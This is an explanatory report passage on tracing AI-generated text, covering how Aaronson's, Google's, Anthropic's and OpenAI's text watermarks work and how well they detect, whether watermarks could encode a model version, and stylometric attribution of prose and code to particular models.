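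Aaronson's scheme uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each possible next token. It then picks the token with the highest value of *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. Raschka (2026) illustrates watermarking with four possible next words: "grey" (50%), "overcast" (30%), "gloomy" (15%) and "cloudy" (5%). If their values of *r* are 0.4, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, then "grey" has the value 0.4² = 0.16, "overcast" has about 0.30, and the other two are close to zero, so the software picks "overcast". Over many keys, the software picks each word in proportion to its probability.

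The detector recomputes *r* for each token in the text and adds up the values of −ln(1 − *r*). In this example, "overcast" adds about 1.2. The average per token is 1 in unmarked text. In marked text, it is 1.5 for tokens to which the model gave a probability of one half and about 2.1 for those with a probability of one quarter. For tokens the model was certain to choose, it is 1, as in unmarked text.

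This calculation uses neither the prompt nor the model's probabilities, which matters to a third party who has only the published text. A reader of Aaronson's blog asked how detection could work on a chatbot's answer posted without the question, since the question affects every probability. Aaronson replied that this was the main technical problem his scheme solved. The key favours certain short sequences of tokens whatever the prompt, so the detector can look for those sequences in the text alone.

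Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text keeps this principle but chooses the token through a tournament. According to Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, the software uses the key and the last few tokens to assign every token in the vocabulary one pseudorandom bit per round. It draws candidates according to the model's probabilities and pairs them off. The candidate with the higher bit for that round wins, and a random choice settles ties. Three rounds require eight candidates, and each further round doubles the number.

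In Raschka's example, "grey" has the bits 1, 0, 1, "overcast" has 0, 1, 0 and "gloomy" has 0, 0, 1. Suppose the eight candidates are four copies of "grey", three of "overcast" and one of "gloomy":

| Round | Pairs | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | grey–overcast, grey–grey, overcast–gloomy, grey–overcast | grey, grey, overcast (after a tie), grey |
| 2 | grey–grey, overcast–grey | grey, overcast |
| 3 | grey–overcast | grey |

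"Grey" wins, and two of its three bits are 1. If all eight candidates had been the same word, that word would have won whatever its bits were, so the tournament has no effect when the model gives one word all the probability.

To test a text, the detector recomputes the bits of every token. About half the bits are 1 in unmarked text, and the share is higher in marked text. *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) analyses two ways of turning the bits into a result: a simple average and a Bayesian score. The Bayesian score estimates the probability of a watermark, using a weight for each round learned from marked and unmarked examples. The system generally computes the bits from four tokens of context, according to *Watermarking* (2026), and it can return no answer when the evidence is unclear.

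### How textGrain keeps some of the randomness

In Aaronson's scheme, the key and the context fully determine each word, so the same prompt tends to produce the same text. OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, avoids this by keeping part of the choice random. OpenAI announced it on 5 October 2026 and published a technical report by Xiang Li, Weijie Su and colleagues.

Li gave a simplified example in an interview with a Chinese science newspaper (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). Suppose a model is equally likely to describe the weather as "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the two words are still equally likely. Under any particular key, the software still draws the word at random, but one word is more likely than the other.

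*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes how the software sorts the vocabulary into groups and uses the key to compute their scores. It then moves probability towards the groups with high scores. A setting called the entropy budget limits this shift to a set fraction of the entropy. The detector finds the score of each token's group, converts it to a number *Y* between 0 and 1, and adds up −ln(1 − *Y*) over the tokens, much as in Aaronson's scheme.

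Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that textGrain is harder to detect than Aaronson's scheme when the model has little freedom in choosing tokens. They consider an unedited text of *n* tokens in which the model was nearly certain of every token. Under the basic settings they analyse, textGrain becomes undetectable once the chance of a token other than the most likely one falls well below 1/√*n*, whereas Aaronson's scheme works down to about 1/*n*. For 10,000 tokens, these limits are roughly 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, but the theorem is about very long texts, so the figures give only a sense of scale. The loss of detectability comes from OpenAI's particular design of textGrain. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also constructed a toy scheme that uses up as much entropy but remains detectable in a case where textGrain does not.

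### Which text has a watermark

Google has watermarked text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). Anthropic announced its watermark, a version of SynthID-Text, in August 2026. It applies worldwide, including to Claude's text on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

The support table in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. According to the table, text from six of the older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) may not reliably have the watermark if the user changed the temperature, top_p or top_k. The last two settings restrict sampling to the more probable tokens. A company that runs Opus 4.6 at a low temperature in its own product may therefore be publishing text that Anthropic's detector would miss.

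A model's inclusion in the table also does not mean all its past output has a watermark. In mid-August, Anthropic was still working to add watermarks to models released before 2 August 2026. An article written with Opus 4.6 in March has no watermark, although the model is now in the table.

OpenAI's coverage depends more on where the user is. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI planned to turn textGrain on for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the European Union over the weeks after the announcement. It did not make the watermark a global default, so ChatGPT answers generated elsewhere may not carry it. Developers anywhere can opt in to the watermark for some models through the API.

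### How often the detectors succeed

OpenAI set textGrain's detector to a target false positive rate of 1%. Under favourable conditions, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. These lengths are roughly 150 and 300 words by Rijo's rule of thumb.

OpenAI describes the detection rates for mathematics as "substantially lower", which is expected because mathematical text allows little freedom of wording. The psychology results should not be applied to a contract, a list of drug doses or a computer program. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". The company said in October it would add more detail to its technical report and release the technology as open source.

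OpenAI also reported that textGrain matched or outperformed the other methods it had tested, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures for the comparison. In tests Mistral published on 2 December, its own watermark had a detection rate of 91–95% on 256-token texts at a target false positive rate of 0.1%, higher than SynthID-Text and textGrain. Mistral compared the methods at settings that reduced the variety of the model's answers by a similar amount, because a watermark that reduces variety more is easier to detect. Each company found its own method at least as good as its rivals', so the ranking needs to be tested by someone without a watermark of their own.

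Anthropic had published no false positive or false negative rates for Claude's watermark when The Next Web (2026) covered it in August. Without these rates, someone who receives a positive result from Anthropic cannot tell how strongly it suggests that Claude was involved. OpenAI's figures are no substitute because the two companies use different methods, models and thresholds.

### The weak signal in code

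Code often has to be exact, and Anthropic says code generally contains less of the watermark than other kinds of text. The watermark has no effect where a different token would break the program, but it can affect arbitrary choices, such as the wording of comments. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) also gives coding as an example of a task where watermarking is especially hard, because the next token is nearly fixed. *Invisible Entropy* (2025) uses code generation as its representative test of text that leaves little choice of next token.

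Aaronson is more optimistic. When a reader asked whether code had enough entropy, he answered that most code should have plenty. Programmers can choose variable names and spacing, they can write `c=a+b` or `c=b+a`, and a program contains many small problems with several valid solutions.

However, the number of valid ways to write a program sets only an upper limit on what a watermark can use. How much it can actually use depends on how the model divides its probability among them. If the model gives the variable name `password` a probability of 98%, a valid alternative such as `pwd` is of little use to the watermark. Once the model has chosen a name, later uses of it are also nearly fixed. A long program with many comments may still contain enough free choices for detection, while a short function may not. Neither Aaronson nor Anthropic gives a detection rate for code that would show how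 many free choices are enough.

Finding a watermark in a whole program may not show who wrote the part that did the harm. In the earlier example of a login file, the flaw was in line 40. That line would probably have about a dozen tokens, most of them fixed by the rules of the programming language, so a detector that found a watermark in the file could not show whether a model or a person wrote the line. A commit record that lists the author of each block of lines would be more useful, if one exists.

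### The dispute over quality

Some users object that a watermark must make the model's writing worse. John Gruber, of the technology blog Daring Fireball, called Claude's watermark an adulteration of text. In a passage quoted by a commenter on Aaronson's blog, he wrote that he could not see how word choice could carry a detectable signal "without affecting the meaning of the prose".

Aaronson answers that the watermark has no original text to damage, because only probabilities exist until the software draws the tokens. A pseudorandom draw selects from those probabilities just as a random one would. Goedecke similarly compares a watermark to replacing coin tosses with a rule that looks up words in an encyclopaedia, and argues that watermarked models will be no less capable. Gruber's objection is stronger against the green-list scheme, which changes the average probabilities. Another commenter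 pointed out that an explanation Gruber linked to mainly demonstrated that kind of watermark.

The published tests support Aaronson. Google served watermarked text to some Gemini users in an experiment covering about 20 million responses, and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings between marked and unmarked responses. Human raters who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality. OpenAI found no meaningful loss in its Astra model's scores on several benchmarks.

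There is less evidence about agents, which may take many steps, so an early choice can affect the rest of a task. Mistral found no significant difference on agentic benchmarks, but all these results, including Mistral's, come from companies that developed the watermarks. An average over many tasks could also hide a small effect on an unusual one. The guarantee of unchanged probabilities applies to an average over keys, so a provider that keeps one key for a long time will push the same choice in the same direction whenever the same context recurs. This can make repeated answers more alike.

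### What a positive result means

Anthropic says a watermark can show only that Claude was "likely involved with the content at some point". It cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude has a watermark throughout, because Claude chose every word of it.

If a journalist wrote an article in French that made a false accusation and asked Claude to translate it into English, the English version would probably test positive for the watermark, although the accusation came from the journalist. If the journalist asked Claude only to correct the punctuation, nearly all the words would still be the journalist's, and Claude's changes might be too few to detect. Someone may also have altered the text after Claude produced it, or combined it with other writing.

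OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. According to 樊's article, OpenAI says the watermark cannot show how much of a text a person wrote, which account produced it, whether it is true, or who owns it or is legally responsible for it.

Each provider uses its own key, so a positive result is evidence that a particular provider's model helped produce the text, subject to the false positive rate. The result can identify the model version only if the provider used a different key or pattern for each version.

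A positive result also applies to the passage as a whole. If a reporter invents a quotation in a 900-word article that includes 400 words from a model, the model's words may be enough for a detection. Testing the quotation separately would be more relevant, but it may be too short for the test to detect a watermark.

### What a negative result leaves open

A negative result does not show that a person wrote the text. Anthropic's key can detect only Claude's watermark, so the text may come from another provider's model or from one that has no watermark at all. It may also come from Claude, for instance if:

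- the model did not yet have a watermark when it produced the text;
- the user ran one of the six older models with changed sampling settings;
- the passage was too short or its wording too constrained;
- someone edited, paraphrased or translated the text afterwards, which can remove most of the signal.

Whether text from an OpenAI model carries the company's textGrain watermark depends on when it was generated and on the user's location and settings. In February 2026, Ars Technica published false quotations that Benj Edwards said came from ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced textGrain eight months later, so a negative result from its detector would not show whether his account was right.

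A negative result is evidence against a provider being the source only if the investigator knows that the provider's product was adding watermarks at that time and place, and that the passage is long, freely worded and unedited. Even then, the detector would miss about 5% of watermarked texts, going by OpenAI's figures for 400-token psychology passages.

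## Whether a watermark can carry the version

A watermark could in principle identify the model version as well as the provider. The provider would have to either use a different key for each version or hide a short version code in the choice of words.

### What current detectors report

Anthropic's and OpenAI's detectors each test only for their own company's watermark. Neither Anthropic's watermark announcement nor its help page mentions separate keys for different versions or a detector that identifies the version. The help page says Anthropic applies the watermark "at the model level", but explains that this means the mark is present whichever Claude product the text came from. Anthropic has promised more detailed technical guidance, which could clarify whether the 19 models in its table share a key.

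The textGrain score that Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee analyse is a single total that measures the strength of OpenAI's watermark and cannot carry a message.

A text's date may narrow down the version a little. Anthropic added the watermark to its newer models first, so a positive result on an article from the first weeks after that would point towards one of the newer models. But an investigator would need to know when each older model got its watermark, and Anthropic's table gives no dates.

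### A separate key for each version

The simplest way to add the version is to create a new key for each release. The tester then runs the detector with each key and sees which matches.

Testing a text against more keys makes a false match more likely. Suppose a tester checks an article written by a person against 19 keys, each with a false positive rate of 1%. The chance that all 19 tests are negative is 0.99¹⁹, or about 83%, so there is about a 17% chance that at least one version falsely matches. This assumes that the tests are independent, which is reasonable for unrelated keys. Even if they were not, the chance could not exceed 19%.

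To keep the overall rate at 1%, the tester must divide it among the keys, leaving about 0.05% for each. A stricter threshold requires more text. The table shows how much more for the earlier green-list example, in which 65% of the tokens in a marked text are green, compared with 50% by chance.

| Keys tested | False positive rate per key | Threshold for *z* | Tokens needed to detect 95% of marked texts |
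|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% | 2.33 | about 170 |
| 19 | 0.053% | 3.28 | about 260 |
| 190 | 0.0053% | 3.88 | about 330 |

Going from one key to 19 requires about 50% more text. After that, multiplying the number of keys by ten adds only about 70 tokens to the text required, because higher values of *z* quickly become very rare in unmarked text.

If one of the 19 versions wrote the text, the tester can pick the key with the highest score. In a 200-token text, the right key would average a *z* of about 4.2, while the highest of the 18 wrong keys would average about 1.8.

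A provider could also use two marks, one with a key shared by all its versions and one with a key for the version. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2024) describes a scheme that allows this nesting. The tester would first use the shared key to check for the provider's mark and would compare the version keys only if that test was positive. However, both marks depend on the model's same limited freedom in choosing words.

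### A version code in the choice of words

The alternative is a multi-bit watermark, which hides a message, or payload, in the text. *HiMark* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions model IDs as one possible payload. Four bits can distinguish only 16 versions, so 19 versions need five bits.

A basic scheme works as follows:

1. For each token, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to choose which of the five bits the token will carry. It also splits the vocabulary into a "0" half and a "1" half.
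2. It raises the chance of a token from the half that matches the bit.
3. The detector repeats the assignment and the split, counts each token as a vote on its bit, and takes the majority for each bit.

Suppose version 13 has the code 01101. In a 200-token text, each bit gets about 40 votes. If each vote has a 65% chance of being right, the majority is right for a given bit about 97% of the time, but all five bits are right in only about 87% of texts. One wrong bit can lead to the wrong version. If only the last bit is misread, the result is 01100, the code for version 12.

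Error-correcting codes reduce this risk by turning the message into a longer string, chosen so that different messages have very different strings. In the simplest case, 00000 stands for 0 and 11111 for 1. A detector that reads 01000 can tell that the message was probably 0. Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026), in *Look It Up*, turn each 24-bit message into a string of 127 bits and put one bit in each token. There are almost 17 million such strings, and any two differ in at least 35 places. The detector can therefore find the right one even if it misreads 17 of the 127 bits.

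*WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lets each token carry votes on several bits at once. It makes ten small adjustments to the token's probabilities, and each gives a vote on one bit. The detector also considers the margins, so 100 votes to 99 counts for much less than 100 to 0.

In one test, software embedded 32-bit messages in 200-token texts, with and without error correction. Without it, the detector read 96.7% of the bits correctly but recovered only 55.9% of the complete messages. Error correction doubled the number of bits the software had to embed, and the share read correctly fell to 90.5%, but the detector could repair many of the errors and recovered 89.8% of the messages.

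### How much text a payload needs

Some papers report the share of bits read correctly, which can overstate how well a method would identify a version. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) reports a bit accuracy of more than 90% for a 32-bit message in 500 tokens, compared with about 80% for the best earlier method. If errors were independent and nothing corrected them, a method with 90% bit accuracy would recover the whole message only about 3% of the time.

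Zhu and colleagues report an accuracy of 97.4% for 8-bit messages in 50 tokens and 99.2% in 100 tokens. These figures appear to be the share of individual bits recovered correctly, since one rival method scored 49%, about what guessing each bit would give. If errors are independent, their method would recover all eight bits in about 81% of the 50-token texts and 94% of the 100-token ones.

Park and colleagues also report how often they recovered the whole message from unedited text:

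| Payload | Text length | Tokens per bit | Whole messages recovered |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 bits | 100 tokens | 8.3 | 97.7% |
| 16 bits | 100 tokens | 6.3 | 92.8% |
| 16 bits | 150 tokens | 9.4 | 97.9% |
| 32 bits | 200 tokens | 6.3 | 89.4% |
| 48 bits | 500 tokens | 10.4 | 96.9% |
| 64 bits | 500 tokens | 7.8 | 89.3% |

In these tests, about six to eight tokens per bit were enough to recover roughly 90% of messages, and eight to ten were enough to recover about 97%. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms lowered the recovery rate for 16-bit messages in 200-token texts from 99.0% to 81.8%.

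Janas and colleagues report near-perfect recovery of 16 to 24 bits from 200 tokens, and strong results from 127 tokens, which is about five tokens per bit for the longest message. They achieve this by strongly biasing the model's choice of words. Their software can pick a word from the favoured half even if the model gave another word up to 400 times the probability. The results were weaker for very short texts from some instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, as chatbots are.

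None of these papers tests a five-bit message. Since a 12-bit message fits in 100 tokens, five bits should fit too if the model has similar freedom in its wording. But the tests mostly used small open models continuing web pages or news articles, and a commercial chatbot's answer may allow less freedom in wording.

Five bits also leave little room for checking the result. A simple decoder returns a code for any text, even one without a watermark. If 19 of the 32 possible codes are in use, a random code matches a real version 59% of the time. With a 12-bit payload, this falls to about 0.5%, so a provider might choose a longer payload than it needs to identify its versions.

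A separate test for the watermark's presence would also help. Park and colleagues reserve two of the ten adjustments for such a test, which keeps the threshold for *z* near 2.3. BiMark, an earlier method that infers presence from the votes used to read the message, needs a threshold of 4.5 for 16-bit messages and 5.6 for 32-bit messages. But the reserved adjustments no longer carry the message, so recovery of 32-bit messages from 200 tokens fell from 89.8% to 71.2%.

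### The theoretical minimum

*Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines how much text any method would need for four tasks: detecting a watermark, attributing a text to one of *N* users, extracting a hidden message, and locating the marked part. The results on users give a good idea of how much text it would take to identify one of *N* versions. However, they assume that all the keys belong to the same model, whereas each version has its own word probabilities.

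They first consider marks that slightly change the probabilities, like the green list. Let *Δ* be the largest average change allowed per token, measured in nats (a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). A text of *n* tokens then reveals at most *nΔ* nats about which key the software used, while naming one of *N* keys takes ln *N* nats. It follows that

error rate ≥ 1 − (*nΔ* + ln 2) / ln *N*

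If *Δ* is 0.01, identifying one of 19 versions with a 5% error rate takes at least 210 tokens, and identifying one of a million users takes at least 1,240. A 40-token quotation contains at most 0.4 nats of information about the version, so a tester who had only the quotation would name the wrong one of 19 versions at least 63% of the time.

Detection needs an amount of text proportional to 1/*Δ*, regardless of the number of users. Some texts are therefore long enough to show a watermark but too short to attribute. In a simulation with 4,096 users and 1,400 tokens, Li and colleagues detected the watermark 99% of the time but named the right user only 28% of the time.

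This gap grows with the logarithm of *N*, so it matters much less for versions than for users. In a test of the green list on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, attribution needed 16 tokens to reach 50% accuracy with 256 users and 61 tokens with 268 million. Each doubling of users added about 2.3 tokens.

A different limit applies to watermarks that leave the probabilities unchanged on average, as Google's and Anthropic's do. Identifying the version then takes at least about ln *N* / *h* tokens, where *h* is the average entropy per token in nats, because a wrong key produces the same text only by chance, with the probability the text would have had without a watermark. To keep the total risk of naming a wrong version to 1% with 19 keys, the tester should name a version only if that probability is below 1 in 1,900. Text from GPT-2 has about 3.8 nats per token, so each token makes the text about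 45 times less probable, and two typical tokens would be enough.

No investigator could name a version from two words, because the result assumes that the tester knows the model's exact probabilities, which depend on the prompt, and has unedited text aligned exactly with the key. The formula is also meant for large *N*. Li and colleagues leave the minimum for edited text as an open problem. They also found that a tester who accepts any matching key, without checking how improbable the text is, needs about 1.6 times as much text for the same guarantee. This ratio barely varied across the three language models they measured.

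Extracting an *ℓ*-bit message is as hard as choosing among 2^*ℓ* keys, so in theory reading a five-bit payload is about as hard as picking the right key out of 32. In watermarks that change the model's output probabilities, information that identifies a user leaves less room for a version code.

Localisation matters when only part of an article came from a model. If the watermark sits in only a few places, an excerpt may miss it. At least 20 positions in a 1,000-token text must carry the mark for every 50-token excerpt to contain part of it. Text watermarks usually spread over the whole passage, but a short excerpt still contains too little evidence of the mark.

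### Reasons for and against adding the version

These results suggest that a provider could include the version in a watermark on long, freely worded and unedited prose, though the text would need to be somewhat longer than for a watermark without it. An investigator with a detector could then read the version from the text, without finding the user or asking for logs. The watermark would also help a provider comply with any law that requires a version number.

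The main objection is privacy. *Watermarks Without Verification* lists the fear that watermarks secretly encode identifying information among users' four main complaints. Anthropic says that nothing in its watermark or key could reveal a user, an organisation or a chat. A five-bit version code would be consistent with that statement, because its 32 values cannot single out one user among millions. A 32-bit payload could number four billion accounts individually, and Park and colleagues use a user ID as their example of a message. People without the key cannot read the payload, so they would have to trust the provider, or an auditor with the key, to tell them what it contains.

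Even a version code could reveal something about a user if few people had that version. If OpenAI had given its April 2025 update to GPT-4o a code, finding that code in a text written before the launch would have shown that it came from one of the few users who had the update during testing.

A payload may also reduce the quality of the text. Park and colleagues found almost no change in summaries, but their watermarked translations scored 23.2 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference, compared with 25.2 without a watermark. They did not compare this with a watermark that carries no payload, so the loss may come from watermarking in general. Computing time varies widely between methods. On the same graphics card, Zhu and colleagues needed 2.4 seconds per sample for their own method and 0.75 seconds for BiMark.

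For each release, the provider would have to create a key or code, install it wherever it serves the model, and keep a record of it for as long as anyone might want to test an old text. It would also have to decide which changes need a new code. GPT-4o's five major updates in its first year would have needed five codes, although users saw one name. The watermark would not show a change to the system prompt unless the provider gave that change a code too. A practical advantage of separate keys is that if one leaks, results for the other versions remain reliable.

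These options are much less useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Whoever runs such a model controls the software that samples its tokens and can leave out the watermark.

*OpenStamp* (2026) instead puts the mark into the weights of the model's last layer, which turns its internal calculations into token scores. A developer could give each release its own mark, and the mark would not depend on the operator's software. The mark withstood paraphrasing and further training better than earlier methods did, but *OpenStamp* leaves detection with statistical guarantees to future work. Without those guarantees, a match would be hard to use as evidence that a particular version produced the output.

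## Attribution by the style of prose and code

Stylometric attribution infers which model produced a text or program from its habits of style. These habits appear in a model's output without anyone adding them, unlike a watermark, which the provider has to add, or a commit trailer, which a tool or programmer has to write. The method requires only the artifact and samples of the candidate models' output. Researchers first used it on human authors, who often leave few texts to compare. If a candidate model still runs, an investigator can generate as many samples from it as they can pay for.

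### From samples to a score

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the candidate models and give them all the same prompts, ideally for the kind of text or code under investigation.
2. Describe each sample with numbers (features), such as the average length of its sentences.
3. Train a classifier, a program that learns which combinations of features go with which model.
4. Test the classifier on samples it did not train on, then run it on the artifact.

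The classifier can output only the labels that the investigator gave the samples. If the investigator labels samples from both GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 as "GPT", even a correct result identifies only the model family.

Prose and code offer similar kinds of features:

| Kind of feature | In prose | In code |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Headings, bullet lists, number of paragraphs | Indentation, blank lines, position of braces |
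| Word choice | Favourite words and phrases, share of words like "the" and "of" | Length of variable names, `userName` or `user_name` |
| Explanation | Set openings and closings | Number and wording of comments |
| Structure | Sentence length, order of nouns, verbs and adjectives | Depth of nesting, shape of the syntax tree |

A syntax tree shows which parts of a program sit inside others. In the tree for `if (x > 0) return x;`, the "if" has a comparison and a "return" beneath it. A classifier can count how often that pattern occurs, and renaming `x` does not change the count.

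Readers can notice some habits without any tools. Bisztray and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for a C program that prints one sentence. The two programs had identical instructions, but GPT-4o added two comments explaining them and GPT-4.1 added none. For prose, *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) mentions that GPT-5.2 kept using the phrase "not verifiable as stated" when it assessed political claims.

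A simple classifier learns a weight for each feature and each candidate. It multiplies the artifact's features by the weights and adds up the results to give each candidate a score. It then turns the scores into probabilities with the formula a language model uses for tokens, at a temperature of 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three candidates become 67%, 24% and 9%. More elaborate classifiers start from a trained language model and learn their own features from the raw text.

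An investigator can also ask a chatbot which model wrote a text. Dietrich tested this on political analyses by four models. Without examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right model 70.4% of the time, while Llama 3.3 did no better than guessing. With 40 labelled examples, Claude reached 99.6%, but Llama only 38.7%. A chatbot's answer without examples is therefore weak evidence, and Claude's high accuracy again depended on having samples from every candidate.

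### Which habits of prose identify a model

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) measured how much each kind of feature helps identify a model. They gave 799 prompts to eight models, each from a different family, and trained classifiers to tell which model wrote each answer. No prompt had answers in both the training data and the test data. The labels were individual models, such as GPT-4.1, but with only one model per family, the test shows only that the families differ.

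The test was then repeated on altered text. One alteration removed formatting, capitals, punctuation, and the opening and closing words, where models often use stock phrases. In the harshest version, GPT-4o mini first paraphrased the whole answer. Guessing would give 12.5% accuracy.

| Features | Original text | Formatting and punctuation removed | Paraphrased, then the same removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
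| Layout, length and punctuation | 52.4% | 25.6% | 23.1% |
| Vocabulary statistics and grammar | 60.7% | 49.6% | 41.8% |
| Words and letter sequences | 80.1% | 67.8% | 53.9% |
| Meaning, as measured by another AI model | 66.0% | 50.9% | 41.9% |
| All four together | 81.4% | 67.0% | 55.9% |

When someone pastes a chatbot's answer into an article, its word choice survives much better than its headings and bullet lists, which are the features readers notice first but also the easiest to lose.

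The kind of task made an even larger difference. In a further test, Modarres and colleagues trained the classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth. It identified the right model for 95% of the arguments and pieces of advice, 88% of the creative writing and 85% of the explanations. Accuracy fell to 39% for texts that combined several supplied sources and to 36% for rewritten passages. In those two tasks, the source material largely determines what the text says and in what order, so the model's own habits affect the text less.

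This makes the false quotations in Ars Technica harder to trace. According to Benj Edwards, they came from ChatGPT's paraphrase of a blog post, which is a form of rewriting. The classifier recognised only 12.5% of GPT-4.1's rewritten passages, no better than guessing, but 75% of Claude Haiku 4.5's, so the difficulty also depends on the model.

The quotations were also short. On paraphrased text without formatting, accuracy was 22% to 27% for 50-word excerpts, compared with about 50% for complete answers of at least 400 words. Accuracy was higher for the last 50 words of an answer than for the first 50.

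Samples also need to be in the same language as the artifact. A classifier that Modarres and colleagues trained on English answers identified the right model for only 35% of Persian answers, while one trained on Persian reached 86%. *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (2026), which covers 18 languages, also found that methods transfer poorly between distant language families.

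Modarres and colleagues warn that the traces in a commercial model's output may partly reflect the software that serves it, so even a correct match may not come from the model's weights alone. For example, the line in Claude Code's system prompt that capped the length of replies could have changed several layout features while the model version stayed the same. Samples collected through the API might then differ in style from an artifact that the same version produced in Claude Code.

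### Recognising a family after a new release

A classifier may have to identify text from a model version released after the classifier was trained. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set, MAABench, to measure the effect of this, and a method, ATLAS, to reduce it. MAABench contains 228,520 texts of roughly 90 to 220 words from five model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. The classifiers were trained on one version from each family and tested on three later ones. For Claude, the training version was Opus 4.6 and the test versions were Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

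ATLAS learns to predict the text of each model family, whereas most earlier methods directly learn the differences between the candidates. For each family, it trains a small add-on to the same open model, Qwen2.5-7B, that makes the family's typical wording more probable. To test an artifact, it computes the probability of each token with each add-on.

Simply multiplying these probabilities would let a single odd word decide the result. Suppose nine of a text's ten tokens are each twice as probable under family A as under family B, and the tenth is 1,000 times as probable under B. The nine tokens together favour A by a factor of 2⁹ = 512, so the tenth alone makes the product favour B.

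ATLAS limits the influence of each token. In the simplest form of its rule, with two families, the family that gives a token the higher probability scores 1, and the other scores the lower probability divided by the higher. A then scores 1 on nine tokens and 0.001 on the tenth, an average of 0.90. B scores 0.5 on nine and 1 on the tenth, an average of 0.55, so A wins. The full rule averages these scores with those from three versions that penalize the lower probability less, and A still wins, by 0.92 to 0.77.

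The results show which kind of change does the most damage. Guessing would give 20%.

| What differs from the training data | ATLAS | Best earlier method |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 99.72% | 99.58% |
| Kind of text | 97.97% | 95.31% |
| Model version | 84.30% | 71.98% |
| Both | 74.27% | 65.27% |

The new kinds of text were patent abstracts and forum questions, which the models wrote under a different system prompt. Together, these changes lowered ATLAS's accuracy by less than two percentage points, while new model versions lowered it by 15. Accuracy fell further as the versions became more distant from the ones in the training data. More training data improved accuracy only up to a point. With 1,000 samples per family, ATLAS identified 80.1% of the texts from new versions, more than any other method tested did with about 30,000.

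When ATLAS was wrong, it also usually attributed the text to one company, Anthropic. When both the version and the kind of text were new, ATLAS attributed 52.5% of the Gemini texts and 24.2% of the GPT texts to Claude. If an investigator tested 100 such texts each from Claude, Gemini and GPT, at most about 57% of ATLAS's "Claude" answers would be correct, even if it recognised every Claude text. An overall accuracy of 74% would therefore give a misleading idea of the risk of wrongly blaming Anthropic.

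All these tests use the model family as the label. ATLAS is designed to identify the family despite differences between versions, so it cannot identify the version, however well it works.

Kikteva, Romazanov and colleagues (2026), in *Show Me How You Reason and I'll Tell You Who You Are*, look for patterns in how each model argues. Their software finds the claims in a text and the reasons given for them, and maps these as a network. A classifier then learns what each model's networks look like. Rewording a sentence should not change which claim it supports, so this signal should survive editing better than word choice does.

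Their method beat Longformer, a standard text classifier, by up to 27 percentage points on texts that had been paraphrased or translated into another language and back, and by 19 points on texts from unseen model versions. These gains over one baseline do not measure how often the method is right. A classifier has no label for a version missing from its training data, so it can at best identify the model family behind such a text.

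### Code from a single prompt

Classifiers have scored very well on complete programs. Bisztray and colleagues collected 32,000 C programs, 4,000 from each of eight models. Their classifier, CodeT5-Authorship, reads only the first 512 tokens of a program. It separated GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o, and in a separate test it chose correctly among five models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3) in 95.40% of cases. The labels in the five-model test were individual models, but each came from a different family. DeepSeek-V3 was the hardest to recognise; the classifier correctly identified 723 of its 800 test programs.

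Comments were the strongest single cue. When Bisztray and colleagues removed them, another of their classifiers dropped from 92.65% to 85.45% accuracy. A company that strips comments before publishing its code therefore removes some of the evidence, but far from all of it.

*The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 20 models. Each model wrote ten programs for each of 250 tasks, such as building a service that shortens web addresses. The best classifier for five OpenAI models reached 95.76% accuracy. For all 20 models, the paper reports 88.5% in its summary but 85.95% in its results table. The table's figure is probably lower because it comes from a run that used faster, less precise arithmetic, which the researchers say lowers accuracy by one to three percentage points. The training time in the table matches that faster method.

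When a tool replaced the variable and function names in JavaScript programs with short, meaningless ones, accuracy in identifying which of the 20 models wrote them fell only from 85.95% to 83.61%. Removing comments and spacing had nearly the same effect. Tihanyi and colleagues attribute the remaining accuracy to the programs' structure, especially the data flow, which is how values pass between parts of a program. On their measure, two GPT-4o programs typically had a data-flow similarity of 0.46, compared with 0.11 for a GPT-4o program and a GPT-5 program.

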